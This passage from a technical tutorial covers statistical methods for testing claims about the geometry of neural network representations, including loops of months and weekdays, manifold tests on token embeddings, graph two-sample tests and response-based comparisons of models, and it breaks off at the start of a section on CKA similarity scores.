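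The bootstrap should therefore resample years rather than pairs, and recompute the correlation over pairs of the drawn years. A typical resample omits about 37 of the years and repeats some of the others. Two copies of the same year have a distance of zero on both scales, which counts as perfect agreement but contains no information, so the researcher should drop such pairs.

Copies also disturb the neighbour graph. If 1950 appears three times, it takes up three of the ten neighbour places of every year close to it, and the graph may break into pieces. The researcher can compute the path lengths once, from all 100 years, and weight each pair of years by multiplying the number of times each appears in the resample. This is fast, but it ignores uncertainty in the graph. Alternatively, the researcher can draw random halves of 50 different years and rebuild the graph each time. Under the usual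 theory of subsampling, the standard deviation across random halves approximates the standard error of the full estimate without rescaling. Halving the number of points makes the graph coarser, so the researcher should check that the halves give about the same correlation on average as the full set.

The claim also determines what to resample. The twentieth century has only 100 years, and the study used them all. If the claim is about those years alone, the researcher should resample the texts in which they appear, since those texts could have been different. For a claim about how the network represents time in general, the years are a sample, but neighbouring years are not independent. For example, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found kinks at the two world wars in the curve of years formed by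 word vectors trained on Wikipedia. Resampling whole decades would keep together neighbouring years that share such a departure, but ten decades give only a rough interval.

### A scale chosen after the first one failed

A Pearson correlation of 0.99 is limited evidence for a particular scale, because distances on different scales are correlated with each other. Over the 4,950 pairs, distances in a network that followed the logarithmic scale exactly would still have a correlation of about 0.93 with distances on the calendar scale, and about 0.98 with distances on a square-root scale, √(2019 − year). To choose between the logarithm and the square root, a researcher needs an interval for the difference between their correlations with the network's distances, computed on the same resamples so that shared errors cancel out.

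No such interval would account for Modell and colleagues adopting the logarithm after seeing the calendar scale fail, so the logarithm has to be tested on new data. Leaving out every other year would be a weak test, because any smooth scale puts 1951 between 1950 and 1952. Years outside the original range would be more informative. The logarithmic scale gives the years 1800 to 1899 a length of log(219/120) = 0.60 and the years 1900 to 1999 a length of log(119/20) = 1.78, so the nineteenth century should be about a third as long on the curve as the twentieth. On the calendar scale, the two centuries would be equally long. Testing another model with a different release date would show whether the scale is specific to GPT-2.

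Testing held-out values is easier when the experimenter controls the values. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers from normal distributions with means between 300 and 700. As the mean changed, the activations moved along a curve. Linear probes could recognise each mean, and the researchers could construct the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400 without retraining. This supports a smooth progression between neighbouring means, but not any particular scale of distance.

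### Short-circuits in the neighbour graph

Modell and colleagues warn that neighbour graphs are prone to short-circuits, which can cause enormous errors in path length. If a curve bends back close to itself, the graph may link two points that are far apart along the curve. For example, suppose the years are equally spaced along a curve and one very short false link joins 1910 to 1990. This link reduces the shortest-path distance for about a third of all pairs of years.

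They add that a researcher often has to prune the graph by hand to get reasonable distances. But removing links until the distances look right partly creates the correlation that the researcher then reports. It is better to fix a rule in advance, such as removing links longer than three times the median, and apply it to every resample and null dataset as well. Reporting results for several values of K would also show whether they depend on a few links.

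### Two dimensions or two separate features

A loop needs at least two dimensions, but a two-dimensional representation may only be two unrelated features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) propose a way to tell the difference. They call a feature separable if some rotation of the axes makes its coordinates statistically independent, as might be the case for latitude and longitude. A feature is a mixture if it combines features that are never active together, such as separate directions for different breeds of dog, and at least one of them has fewer dimensions than the whole. It is irreducible if it is neither separable nor a mixture.

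Real data rarely meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices for a cloud of points in a plane:

- The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over 1,000 rotations. Mutual information is zero when the coordinates are independent, so a high value counts against separability.
- The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fit inside a narrow band around some line. A low value counts against a mixture.

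They grouped the directions from GPT-2's sparse autoencoders into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by a combination of the two indices. The cluster for days of the week came 9th, the one for months 28th and the one for years 15th.

These ranks are not p-values. Engels and colleagues had already picked out the three clusters by eye because their plots looked circular, and such shapes score highly on the indices. The ranking also depends on how one combines the indices. With another way of combining them that they tried, days came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th.

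The separability index is also biased. Engels and colleagues estimate mutual information by sorting the points into a 40 by 40 grid, and random unevenness in the cell counts raises the estimate even when the coordinates are independent. By a standard approximation, the estimate for independent coordinates that fill the whole grid would be too high by about 0.55 bits with 2,000 points and 0.11 bits with 10,000. Clusters that are rarely active could therefore look irreducible because they have too few points. To build a null distribution, a researcher can rotate the cloud to the angle where its coordinates are least dependent, shuffle one coordinate among the points, and find the minimum estimate over all rotations again.

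Even a clear rejection of separability does not show that the points form a circle, because seven tight clusters scattered around a plane would usually be non-separable too. A simpler test is whether the points follow calendar order. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 6!/2 = 360 orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so the probability of calendar order by chance is about 0.003. A search of four planes in each of 12 layers would produce an average of 48/360 = 0.13 chance matches. For months, there are about 20 million orders, so a realistic search would almost certainly not find calendar order by chance.

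Engels and colleagues also tested whether any representations lie between those of the seven days. In Mistral 7B, the representations of phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" shifted towards the previous and the next day, respectively. This is better evidence of a continuous cycle than seven points alone.

A further experiment tested whether models use the circle of weekdays to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving the activation to another day's place on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. GPT-2 also has a circle, but it answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, about as many as guessing would. A network can therefore have a loop without being able to do the calculation that the loop could help with.

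### Confidence sets for loops

Persistent homology finds holes in a cloud of points. One draws a ball around every point and enlarges all the balls together. A loop is born at the radius where the balls join into a ring, and it dies at the radius where they fill the hole. A persistence diagram plots these two radii for each loop. Noise tends to produce loops that die soon after birth.

Statisticians can attach a confidence set to such a diagram. Suppose every sampled point is within a distance c of the true shape, and every point of the true shape is within c of some sampled point. A stability theorem then guarantees that sampling has moved each birth and death by at most c, so a loop that lasts longer than 2c must correspond to a real one. To find a c that is large enough with 95% probability, statisticians commonly use the distances between the full sample and many small random subsamples.

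The number of points limits what this method can confirm. Suppose the true shape is a circle of radius 1 and the sampled points are spaced evenly around it, without noise. The smallest possible c is then the distance from a point halfway between two neighbours to either of them.

| Points on the circle | Birth of the loop | Death | Lifetime | Smallest possible threshold (2c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
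| 7 (days) | 0.43 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 12 (months) | 0.26 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 365 (dates) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

A loop through the seven days of the week can't pass the test even in this ideal case. A loop through the twelve months could pass if the researcher knew c, but twelve points are too few to estimate c by subsampling. A study of loops in time would do better to use dates, as Modell and colleagues did.

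The basic method also assumes that the points are independent draws from the shape itself. Activations scatter around any simple shape, so the method describes the scattered cloud instead. Versions that first smooth the density of the points tolerate more noise, but their guarantees apply only to loops in the smoothed density. Projection can also create a loop. A helix has no loop but looks like a circle from one end, so a loop seen in two principal components may not exist in the full space.

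### A test of the whole vocabulary

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests the broader assumption that all of a language model's token embeddings (its vectors for tokens before the first layer) lie on a smooth manifold. A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, such as a curve or the surface of a sphere.

Robinson and colleagues test for a manifold by counting the tokens within a radius r of a chosen token. On a d-dimensional manifold, the count grows in proportion to rᵈ for small r, so a plot of log count against log r is a straight line with slope d. A significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold. They also test a more flexible null, the fibre bundle, which allows additional dimensions at small scales. For a narrow strip of paper, for example, the slope is 2 at radii below the strip's width and 1 at larger radii.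 Under this null the slope may fall as the radius grows, but a significant rise is evidence against a fibre bundle.

The tests were run at every token of four models, with a significance level of 0.001. The last column of the table below gives the expected number of false rejections at that level from one test per token, without a correction for multiple testing.

| Model | Tokens | Reject a manifold | Reject a fibre bundle | Expected by chance, uncorrected |
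|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 50 |

Robinson and colleagues report that they applied Holm's correction, which would make even one false rejection in a model unlikely. They conclude that none of the four vocabularies lies on a manifold without sharp curvature, and that three of them also do not form a fibre bundle of that kind. This conclusion depends on the correction, because uncorrected tests of a true manifold would have produced nearly as many rejections as the paper lists.

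The test treats the tokens as a random sample from a smooth distribution, and it is valid only for radii below the manifold's reach. The reach is small if the manifold curves sharply or comes close to itself. Robinson and colleagues estimated it by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, and acknowledge that a highly curved manifold could fit the data if the true reach is smaller than their estimate. Uneven density could also cause a rejection, because the number of tokens in a ball around a token in a sparse area rises steeply once the ball reaches a dense cluster, even though the dimension has not changed.

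The dimension estimates are also a reason for caution. At small radii, the median estimate for Llemma was 4,096, the full width of the embedding. In that many dimensions, increasing the radius by 0.25% would raise the number of tokens within it from one to all 32,016, so the slope depends on tiny differences in distance.

Rejecting a manifold for the whole vocabulary counts against methods that assign a single dimension to all of a model's tokens, but it doesn't rule out that years lie on a curve in a middle layer.

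### Arcs and waves that need no special explanation

Principal component analysis produces smooth arcs from almost any data that change gradually. Suppose that a network's vectors for 100 successive years form a random walk in 4,096 dimensions, each equal to the previous one plus an independent random step. The steps follow no pattern, and any two are almost at right angles. But the walk's first principal component is close to half a cosine wave over the century and holds about 61% of the variance. The second is close to a full wave and holds 15%, and the third is close to one and a half waves and holds 7%.

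Since cos 2t = 2cos²t − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola with the years in order. Adding further components makes the curve appear to ripple. A plot like this is good evidence that neighbouring years have similar vectors, but it isn't evidence that the curve's shape serves a purpose in the network.

A random walk can also pass the test for straight-line distances. In a random walk, squared distance grows in proportion to the time gap, so a jump of five years is only √5 ≈ 2.2 times as long as a step of one year. The shortest path through a neighbour graph therefore uses the longest links available, which span five years when K = 10, and path length over long gaps is close to proportional to the number of years. The Pearson correlation is then high even though Modell and colleagues' hypothesis about nearby values is false. Raising K to 20 would reveal this,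 because the path would move ten years at a time and long paths would become about 30% shorter, whereas on a smooth, densely sampled curve they would hardly change.

### Circles from word co-occurrence

Karkada and colleagues prove that simple patterns in text can produce circles and waves in static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. These vectors approximately encode the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose entries measure how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance.

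Suppose each entry in the 12-by-12 table for months depends only on the time between the two months, so that January and March have the same entry as June and August. Each row is then the row above it shifted by one place. Multiplying the table by a wave that repeats a whole number of times a year gives the same wave, rescaled, so these waves are eigenvectors. Each frequency has a cosine and a sine with the same eigenvalue. If the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, the first two principal components of the month vectors are a cosine and a sine that repeat once a year, which together trace a circle.

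Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the time between two months or years. For months, the variance of the pair of waves with n cycles a year is then roughly proportional to 1/(1 + π²σ²n²), where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, the pair with two cycles has 27% as much variance as the pair with one. The third principal component should therefore rise and fall twice a year, so the loop should bend somewhat in three dimensions. The same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples for years, because years do not wrap around.

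The predictions matched word embeddings trained on 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia and activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The circle of months remained when Karkada and colleagues replaced all co-occurrences between months with the values expected by chance. Many other words, such as "ski", are also seasonal. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the table of months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not.

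The proof does not cover transformers, and one of its simplifying assumptions, that the table has no negative eigenvalues, is false for real text. Karkada and colleagues correctly predict the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, but usually not their absolute sizes. Exact symmetry would make every one-year step the same length, which conflicts with the logarithmic scale for GPT-2. The two studies used different models and processed the activations differently, so a direct comparison on the same network would be useful.

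Given this result, a claim that a network has developed a loop of months in order to do calendar arithmetic should be tested against word embeddings trained on similar text. A circle of months would easily beat shuffled labels or a network with random weights, because both destroy the effect of co-occurrence. The researcher should apply the same choice of components, the same pruning and the same statistic to the network and the embeddings. Training several embeddings on resampled documents would give a null distribution instead of a single score to exceed.

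The network could still use a structure that comes from co-occurrence, and testing this requires interventions like those of Engels and colleagues. Comparing the network's representations with word embeddings can also show what the network adds. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the other meaning of "may" distorts its position so much that Karkada and colleagues left it out when computing the principal components. In Gemma, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer, which could not happen with a fixed vector for each word.

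### Curves hidden among other features

The studies of years and weekdays used sparse autoencoders or simple prompts to isolate the concept. In ordinary activations, many concepts add together, which is called superposition. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces the Manifold Probe for this case. The method assumes that an activation is the sum φ(z) + η, where φ(z) depends only on the concept's value z, η contains everything else, and z and η are independent.

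The method first looks for a smooth function f₁(z) that a linear function of the activations can predict as well as possible. For release dates, f₁ might be the year itself. It then looks for another function f₂, uncorrelated with f₁, and continues in this way. A regression of the activations on each function gives the direction uₖ that encodes it, and the estimated curve is

φ̂(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

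Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Modell fitted the probe on half of the works and tested it on the other half. After a rotation that made the functions easier to read, five functions at layer 16 roughly separated the decades, with test R² values between 0.34 and 0.44. Adding points from the estimated curve to the activations shifted the release years the model gave for 1,400 works from the test half. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had disappeared by layer 20.

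Testing on separate works protects against a curve that fits only the noise in the training half. But the inputs include the creator, as in "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", and a random split can put other Queen songs in the training half. The probe could then predict a song's date from the band's name. Putting all of a creator's works in the same half would prevent this.

The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. Disco songs cluster in the 1970s, so the estimated curve for time would include a direction for disco. More data would not help, because the regression estimates the average activation for each year, which also reflects whatever else is typical of that year. A researcher could reduce the problem by balancing genres across years or fitting the curve separately within each genre.

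A confidence band for the curve is feasible because the probe has a closed-form solution for fixed penalties and is quick to refit. The researcher would resample creators, refit the probe and record φ̂(z) at each year. The individual functions may rotate between resamples, but this leaves φ̂(z) unchanged. Modell notes that large models may require tens of thousands of examples, and suggests reducing the dimension with principal component analysis when there are fewer. Each resample should then repeat the reduction, so that the band includes the uncertainty the reduction adds.

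## Testing whether networks represent the same data differently

A researcher may want to know whether two networks arrange the same inputs differently, for example because one of them never saw a certain topic in training. The two sets of activations don't share a coordinate system, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Statisticians face a similar problem when they compare two brain graphs. Their tests build on the random dot product graph, a model in which the probability of a link between two nodes is the dot product of the nodes' latent positions.

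### Two graphs of the same items

The roundworm *C. elegans* has two wiring diagrams for the same neurons, one for chemical synapses and one for electrical junctions. Tang, Athreya and colleagues (2015), in *A semiparametric two-sample hypothesis testing problem for random graphs*, developed a test of whether two such graphs have the same latent positions. The null hypothesis is that some rotation or reflection turns one set of positions into the other. The researcher embeds each graph separately, rotates one set of estimates to fit the other as closely as possible, and computes

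T = min ‖X̂W − Ŷ‖,

where the rows of X̂ and Ŷ are the estimated positions and the minimum is over all rotations and reflections W. T² is the sum, over all items, of the squared distance between an item's two estimates.

T does not shrink to zero when the null is true, because every item adds sampling error. If 1,000 items have the one-dimensional position 0.5 in both graphs, each estimate has an error variance of 0.75/1,000, so T² is about 1.5 and T is about 1.22, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If every item moves to 0.55 in the second graph, T rises to about 2.0, which is easy to detect. If a single item moves from 0.5 to 0.7, T rises by only 0.016, about half its standard deviation. Du and Tang's test for a single pair of positions suits that case better, since that item's difference is about five standard errors. Tang and colleagues prove that the probability that their test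 detects a difference approaches 1 if the total difference in positions grows without limit as items are added, but they warn that the test can miss a change confined to a fixed number of items.

The critical value comes from a bootstrap. The researcher simulates two new graphs from the first graph's estimated positions, embeds both, computes T, and repeats this a few hundred times. The p-value is the share of simulated T values at least as large as the observed one, with a small correction that keeps it above zero. The researcher then does the same with the second graph's estimated positions and reports the larger p-value.

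Tang and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated graphs with two groups of items. In the first graph, the link probability was 0.5 within groups and 0.2 between them. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level rejected the null hypothesis for different within-group probabilities in the second graph.

| Items | 0.5 (no difference) | 0.55 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 11% | 31% |
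| 200 | 7% | 22% | 96% |
| 500 | 6% | 97% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 100% | 100% |

They also tried a threshold taken directly from the asymptotic theory. It never rejected a true null, but it also never detected the change from 0.5 to 0.55, even with 1,000 items.

The worm's chemical graph has 6,393 links among 279 neurons and its electrical graph has 1,031, so the positions could not plausibly be equal. Tang and colleagues instead tested whether they were equal up to a common scale factor, and rejected this with a p-value below 0.001. They also applied the test to two brain scans from each of 21 people, and it generally matched scans of the same person and distinguished scans of different people. Repeat scans show how much two graphs differ when the subject is the same. The equivalent for neural networks is to train the same architecture on the same data with a new seed.

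### Two graphs of different items

Sometimes the items don't match, or the graphs have different numbers of them. For this case, Tang, Athreya and colleagues (2014), in *A nonparametric two-sample hypothesis testing problem for random graphs*, test whether the two sets of latent positions are draws from the same distribution, up to rotation. Their statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a kernel, a function that scores how close two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The statistic is

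(average kernel within the first set) + (average within the second) − 2 × (average between the sets).

The statistic is 0 if pairs of points have an average score of 0.60 both within and between the sets, and 0.30 if the average between the sets drops to 0.45. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the population value is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Tang and colleagues prove that using estimated positions instead of the true ones makes a negligible difference in large graphs. Athreya and colleagues note that the critical value usually comes from a bootstrap or permutation test.

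The proof requires the matrix of average coordinate products, E[XXᵀ], to have distinct eigenvalues. If two eigenvalues are equal, the embedding may rotate the corresponding axes arbitrarily in each graph, and there are no matched items that could be used to rotate them back. The condition fails for a model with three equal-sized groups, one link probability within every group, and another between every pair of groups.

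When two networks process the same documents, their representations can be matched by document, so the 2015 test is usually the better choice. It has more power, and it can detect differences that the distribution test can't. For example, if the second network used the same set of positions as the first but assigned them to different documents, the two distributions would be identical. The distribution test is useful when the two networks have processed different samples of documents.

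### One p-value for each document

Both tests give one answer for a whole pair of graphs. Duderstadt, Helm and Priebe (2023), in *Comparing Foundation Models using Data Kernels*, wanted to find the individual documents that two networks represent differently. Their method has five steps:

1. Run N documents through each network and obtain one vector per document, for example by averaging over its words.
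2. For each network, link every document to the k others with which its vector has the largest dot products. The resulting graph is the network's data kernel.
3. Embed the two graphs jointly, so that each document gets one position per network in a shared set of coordinates, and measure the distance between the two.
4. Estimate latent positions from the first network's graph, simulate many new graphs from them, and jointly embed each simulated graph with the first network's graph. The distances for a document form its null distribution.
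5. Compare each document's observed distance with its own null distribution to get its p-value.

The joint embedding starts from a table with 2N rows and 2N columns. The first graph fills the top left quarter, the second fills the bottom right, and their average fills the other two. If the graphs have the same latent positions, all four quarters have the same expected values, so each document's two estimated positions nearly coincide. Both sets of positions come from one set of eigenvectors, so they don't need to be rotated into alignment.

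Averaging the graphs also moves an item's two estimated positions closer together. If an item in the one-dimensional example had 270 links in one graph and 230 in the other, with everything else unchanged, separate embeddings would put it at 0.54 and 0.46, while the joint embedding would put it at 0.52 and 0.48. The joint distances therefore understate how far apart the latent positions are, but this does not affect the p-value because the simulated graphs go through the same step.

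### The experiment without plants

Duderstadt and colleagues tried the method on two BERT models trained from random starting weights on DBPedia14, a collection of short encyclopedia articles in 14 classes. They left the articles about plants out of one model's training data. Both models saw the same number of tokens, trained for three passes through the data and reached similar final losses. They ran the test on 10,000 random articles from the evaluation set, with k = 64.

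P-values tended to be lower for articles about plants than for other classes. The p-values for animals and natural places were also shifted towards zero. Duderstadt and colleagues conclude that the baseline model had used what it learned from articles about plants to represent these related subjects.

At the 5% level, 10,000 true nulls would produce about 500 rejections, so a list of significant documents would mean little without a correction. If the 14 classes are equally common in the sample, about 714 articles cover plants, and about 36 of them would be significant by chance. Chance rejections would occur at about the same rate in every class, so they can't explain why plants stand out. The comparison between classes is therefore much better evidence than any single document's p-value.

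Identifying which documents the networks represent differently takes far more computing. A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 documents lowers the threshold to 0.000005, which would require about 200,000 simulated graphs. Each one involves embedding a table with 20,000 rows and columns, and Duderstadt and colleagues list the amount of computing the bootstrap needs as a limitation. With 200 simulated graphs, the smallest valid p-value is 1/201, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure could yield findings only if about 1,000 documents reached that minimum.

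### Whether the simulated null is the right one

Even if the random graph model were correct, the simulated null would contain too little noise. Two independent graphs each have their own chance variation, but Step 4 compares the first network's graph with graphs simulated from positions fitted to that same graph, and those positions already reproduce much of its chance variation. In the one-dimensional example, the difference in an item's number of links has a standard deviation of 19.4 between two independent graphs but only 13.7 between the real and simulated graphs. A test at the nominal 5% level would therefore reject about 17% of true nulls. If the errors are equally large in every direction, it would reject about 22% in two dimensions and about half in ten. Tang and colleagues' bootstrap for matched graphs avoids this problem by simulating both graphs.

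Duderstadt and colleagues report that the p-values are uniformly distributed under the null, as they should be in a valid test. But they obtained this null distribution from the same simulation, so the result shows that the test works for graphs simulated from the fitted model, but not that it works for two trained networks.

The other problem is that links in the simulated graphs are random and independent, whereas those in nearest-neighbour graphs are not. Suppose the fitted model spreads a document's 64 links evenly over 1,000 similar documents. A simulated graph would then repeat each real link with a probability of 0.064, or about four of the 64, whereas two trained networks might share half of them. The simulated distances would be larger than the real ones, and the test could miss genuine differences. This error makes the p-values too large, while the missing noise makes them too small.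 Only an experiment can show which error is larger for a particular pair of networks.

Keeping k at 64 as the number of documents, N, grows also violates a condition of Tang and colleagues' theorem for matched graphs. The theorem requires the largest expected number of links per item to grow faster than (log N)², so k would have to increase with N.

### Separating training data from the seed

The two BERT models differed in their random starting weights as well as their training data, so even a perfectly calibrated test of whether they represent a document identically could not identify which of these caused a difference. Changing the starting weights might also affect some classes more than others. Many encyclopedia articles about species and rivers follow a formula, such as "X is a species of flowering plant in the family Y". Tiny differences between networks may determine which 64 of several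 hundred such articles are nearest to a given one. If so, articles about plants, animals and natural places would have low p-values even if both models had trained on the same articles.

As a control, a researcher can train several networks, each with its own seed, on each version of the data. Training five with plants and five without gives 25 pairs with different data and 20 pairs with the same data. For each pair, the researcher measures the distance between each article's positions in the two networks, then subtracts the average distance for the other classes from the average for plant articles. If leaving out plants matters, this difference should be larger for pairs with different data.

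Each network belongs to nine pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the permutation test should shuffle the networks between the two groups. Ten networks can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. With three networks per group there are only ten ways, so the result could never be significant at the 5% level. This design needs 45 joint embeddings and no simulated graphs. Sellam and colleagues' 25 BERT runs would provide 300 pairs with the same training data, without further training. They could show whether articles about plants vary more between seeds than other articles do, but they could not test the effect of leaving plants out of the training data.

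Another experiment by Duderstadt and colleagues provides some indirect evidence that training data can matter more than the seed. They trained models on different mixtures of articles about plants, artists and educational institutions, computed a distance between each pair of models from the joint embeddings, and plotted seven models on a plane. The arrangement resembled the triangle formed by the training mixtures. Large seed effects would have disrupted this pattern if each model had its own random start.

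A later study compared groups of models instead of single pairs, although it measured their outputs rather than their internal representations. In *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 50 copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 500 question-answer pairs each. Only 25 of the copies had questions about politics in their training data. Because each copy had its own random selection of questions, the differences within each group of 25 indicate how much models vary for reasons other than politics. All 50 copies started from the same pretrained weights, so the study does not cover variation from the pretraining seed.

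### Placing models by their responses

The data kernel perspective space represents each model as a single point, using only the model's responses to a shared set of queries. Suppose there are n models and m queries, and each model answers each query r times. A separate embedding model turns every response into a vector. For model i, the researcher averages the r vectors for each query and stacks the m averages into a table X̄ᵢ. In the version by Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, the distance between models i and j is

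Dᵢⱼ = ‖X̄ᵢ − X̄ⱼ‖ / √m.

The distance between two models is the square root of the mean, across queries, of the squared distance between their average responses. For example, if the squared distance is 0 on one query and 2 on another, the distance between the models is √((0 + 2)/2) = 1.

Classical multidimensional scaling then turns the distances into positions. The researcher squares the distances, subtracts the row and column averages, adds the overall average and multiplies by −½. The result is a table of dot products between the models' positions, measured from their common centre. Its d largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors give the coordinates, as in the spectral embedding of a graph. For example, three models separated by distances of 3, 4 and 5 become the corners of a right-angled triangle, whose location and orientation are arbitrary.

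The positions describe outputs, so by themselves they support no claim about internal activations. Two networks with the same outputs have the same position even if the angles and distances among their activations differ. A single network can also have many positions. In one of Helm and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the 550 "models" were all one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat with different sentences placed before the query. That experiment averaged the network's last-layer activations to get a vector for each response, but only to summarise the text.

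### How accurate the positions are

A model's true position is the one that infinitely many responses to each query would give. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, prove that the estimated positions converge to the true ones, up to rotation and similar changes, when the models and queries are fixed, when the number of queries grows, and when the numbers of queries and models both grow. The main condition is that the variance of a model's responses, averaged over the queries and divided by the number of responses per query, r, goes to zero. If the variance is bounded, r has to grow, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly compared with the number of queries or models. The theorems do not give the size of the error for a given r.

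These proofs divide the distance by m instead of √m. With a fixed set of queries, this only changes the unit, but as queries are added, all distances shrink to zero because the response vectors have limited length. Two models that differ by 1 on every query would be 0.1 apart with 100 queries and 0.01 apart with 10,000. So the results for growing sets of queries are informative only when the distance is divided by √m, and the same condition on r is sufficient in that case.

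As with activations, noise in the responses makes models look further apart than they are. Suppose two identical models give responses with a total variance of 0.2 around their average. With one response per query, the expected squared distance between the models is 0.4, so they appear about 0.63 apart no matter how many queries they answer. With 100 responses per query, they appear about 0.06 apart. If all models are equally variable, the noise adds the same amount to every squared distance, and multidimensional scaling still finds the right leading directions. The noise is more harmful when some models give more varied responses than others. At temperature 0, where a model gives the same response every time, one response per query is enough.

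Acharyya and colleagues' 2026 paper bounds the error for finite samples. With a probability that approaches 1 as models are added, the error in the positions is at most

K (C n/√(mr) + Γ/r) / √λ,

where Γ is an upper limit on the variance of the responses, λ is the smallest eigenvalue that the scaling keeps, K depends on the number of dimensions and the spread of the eigenvalues, and C combines constants from the proof. The first term depends on the total number of responses per model, mr, so adding queries reduces it as much as adding repeated responses. The second term is the effect of response noise, which only repeated responses reduce. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, quote an earlier version of the bound from 2025, which required r to grow faster than n³. In the revised version, with a fixed number of queries, it is enough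 for r to grow faster than n².

The bound held in all 100 simulations for each number of models. With 25 models, the average error was 0.149 and the bound was 0.376. But the theorem does not give a value for the constant in C, and Acharyya and colleagues set it to 0.0005 for the simulations. The simulations are therefore better evidence for how the bound changes with n than for its size. They also tested the bound on responses from Gemma 2 2B to two queries, using about 300 responses per query for eight models and over 17,000 for 35. Most applications use one response per query, so this test provides little evidence about their accuracy.

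For the distance between two particular models, an ordinary confidence interval is more practical. The squared distance is an average over queries, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the squared differences across queries divided by √m, where m is the number of queries. If the squared distance is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.5, then 100 independently sampled queries give a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.50. Taking square roots gives an interval from 0.55 to 0.71 for the distance itself. This interval covers variation across queries but does not correct the bias from response noise. With at least two responses per query, the researcher can remove that bias by splitting each query's responses into halves and multiplying the models' difference in one half by their difference in the other.

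### What the positions predict

In the experiment with 550 versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, half of the added sentences were about R. A. Fisher's work in statistics and half were about his support for eugenics. Helm and colleagues used responses to up to 100 questions about Fisher to predict how often each version would answer "yes" to a question outside that set, "Was RA Fisher great?" The prediction for each version was the value for its nearest neighbour. Predictions became more accurate with more questions and more versions, although adding versions helped little when there were few questions.

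How well a test detects differences between models depends heavily on the queries. Ten queries about politics were about as effective as 50 queries about unrelated topics at identifying which of the 50 fine-tuned copies had been trained on politics. With the ten political queries, the models' scores on the best separating direction had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the amount of political training data, compared with 0.08 (not significant) for ten unrelated queries. A small distance between two models may therefore mean only that the queries did not cover what distinguishes them.

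In a more varied set of 58 models, a model's nearest neighbour in the perspective space predicted its toxicity and bias better than the average of all the other models did, given enough queries. The nearest neighbour also predicted them better than related models did, such as the one the model was fine-tuned from.

Helm, Johnson and Priebe used the method to predict a model's score on a full benchmark from its responses to a few queries and the known responses and scores of other models. They excluded other models from the same family so that the prediction could not rely on closely related models. The table shows the average absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1.

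| Method | Medical questions: 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries | Mathematics: 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the other models | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Model's own score on the sampled queries | 0.429 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.353 | 0.079 | 0.039 |
| Prediction from the perspective space | 0.117 | 0.066 | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.082 | 0.070 |

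With one medical query, the perspective space seems far better than the model's own score, but it is only slightly better than guessing the average of the other models. In mathematics, it is clearly better than that average, but with 64 queries the model's own score is much more accurate than the perspective space.

The original method needs every model to answer the same queries, but often they have not. In one public collection of evaluation results, 59% of pairs of models had no benchmark in common. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, therefore compare responses to similar queries as well as identical ones. They prove that the error in the positions still shrinks as 1/√m, though it is larger when the models' queries have less in common. On 16 tasks from that collection, with eight queries per task, their method's average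 error was 0.060, compared with 0.078 for the original method and 0.081 for the model's own score on the eight queries. On 18 tasks from another suite, the model's own score was the most accurate, with an error of 0.092, compared with 0.109 for the new method and 0.111 for the original.

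## Calibrating similarity scores between networks

Studies that compare many networks usually report one similarity score for each pair instead of testing individual documents. Even two tables of unrelated random numbers can score 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what unrelated networks would have scored and how uncertain the estimate is.

### Scores for unrelated data

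Suppose two networks process the same n inputs. The tables X and Y hold their activations, with one row per input and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

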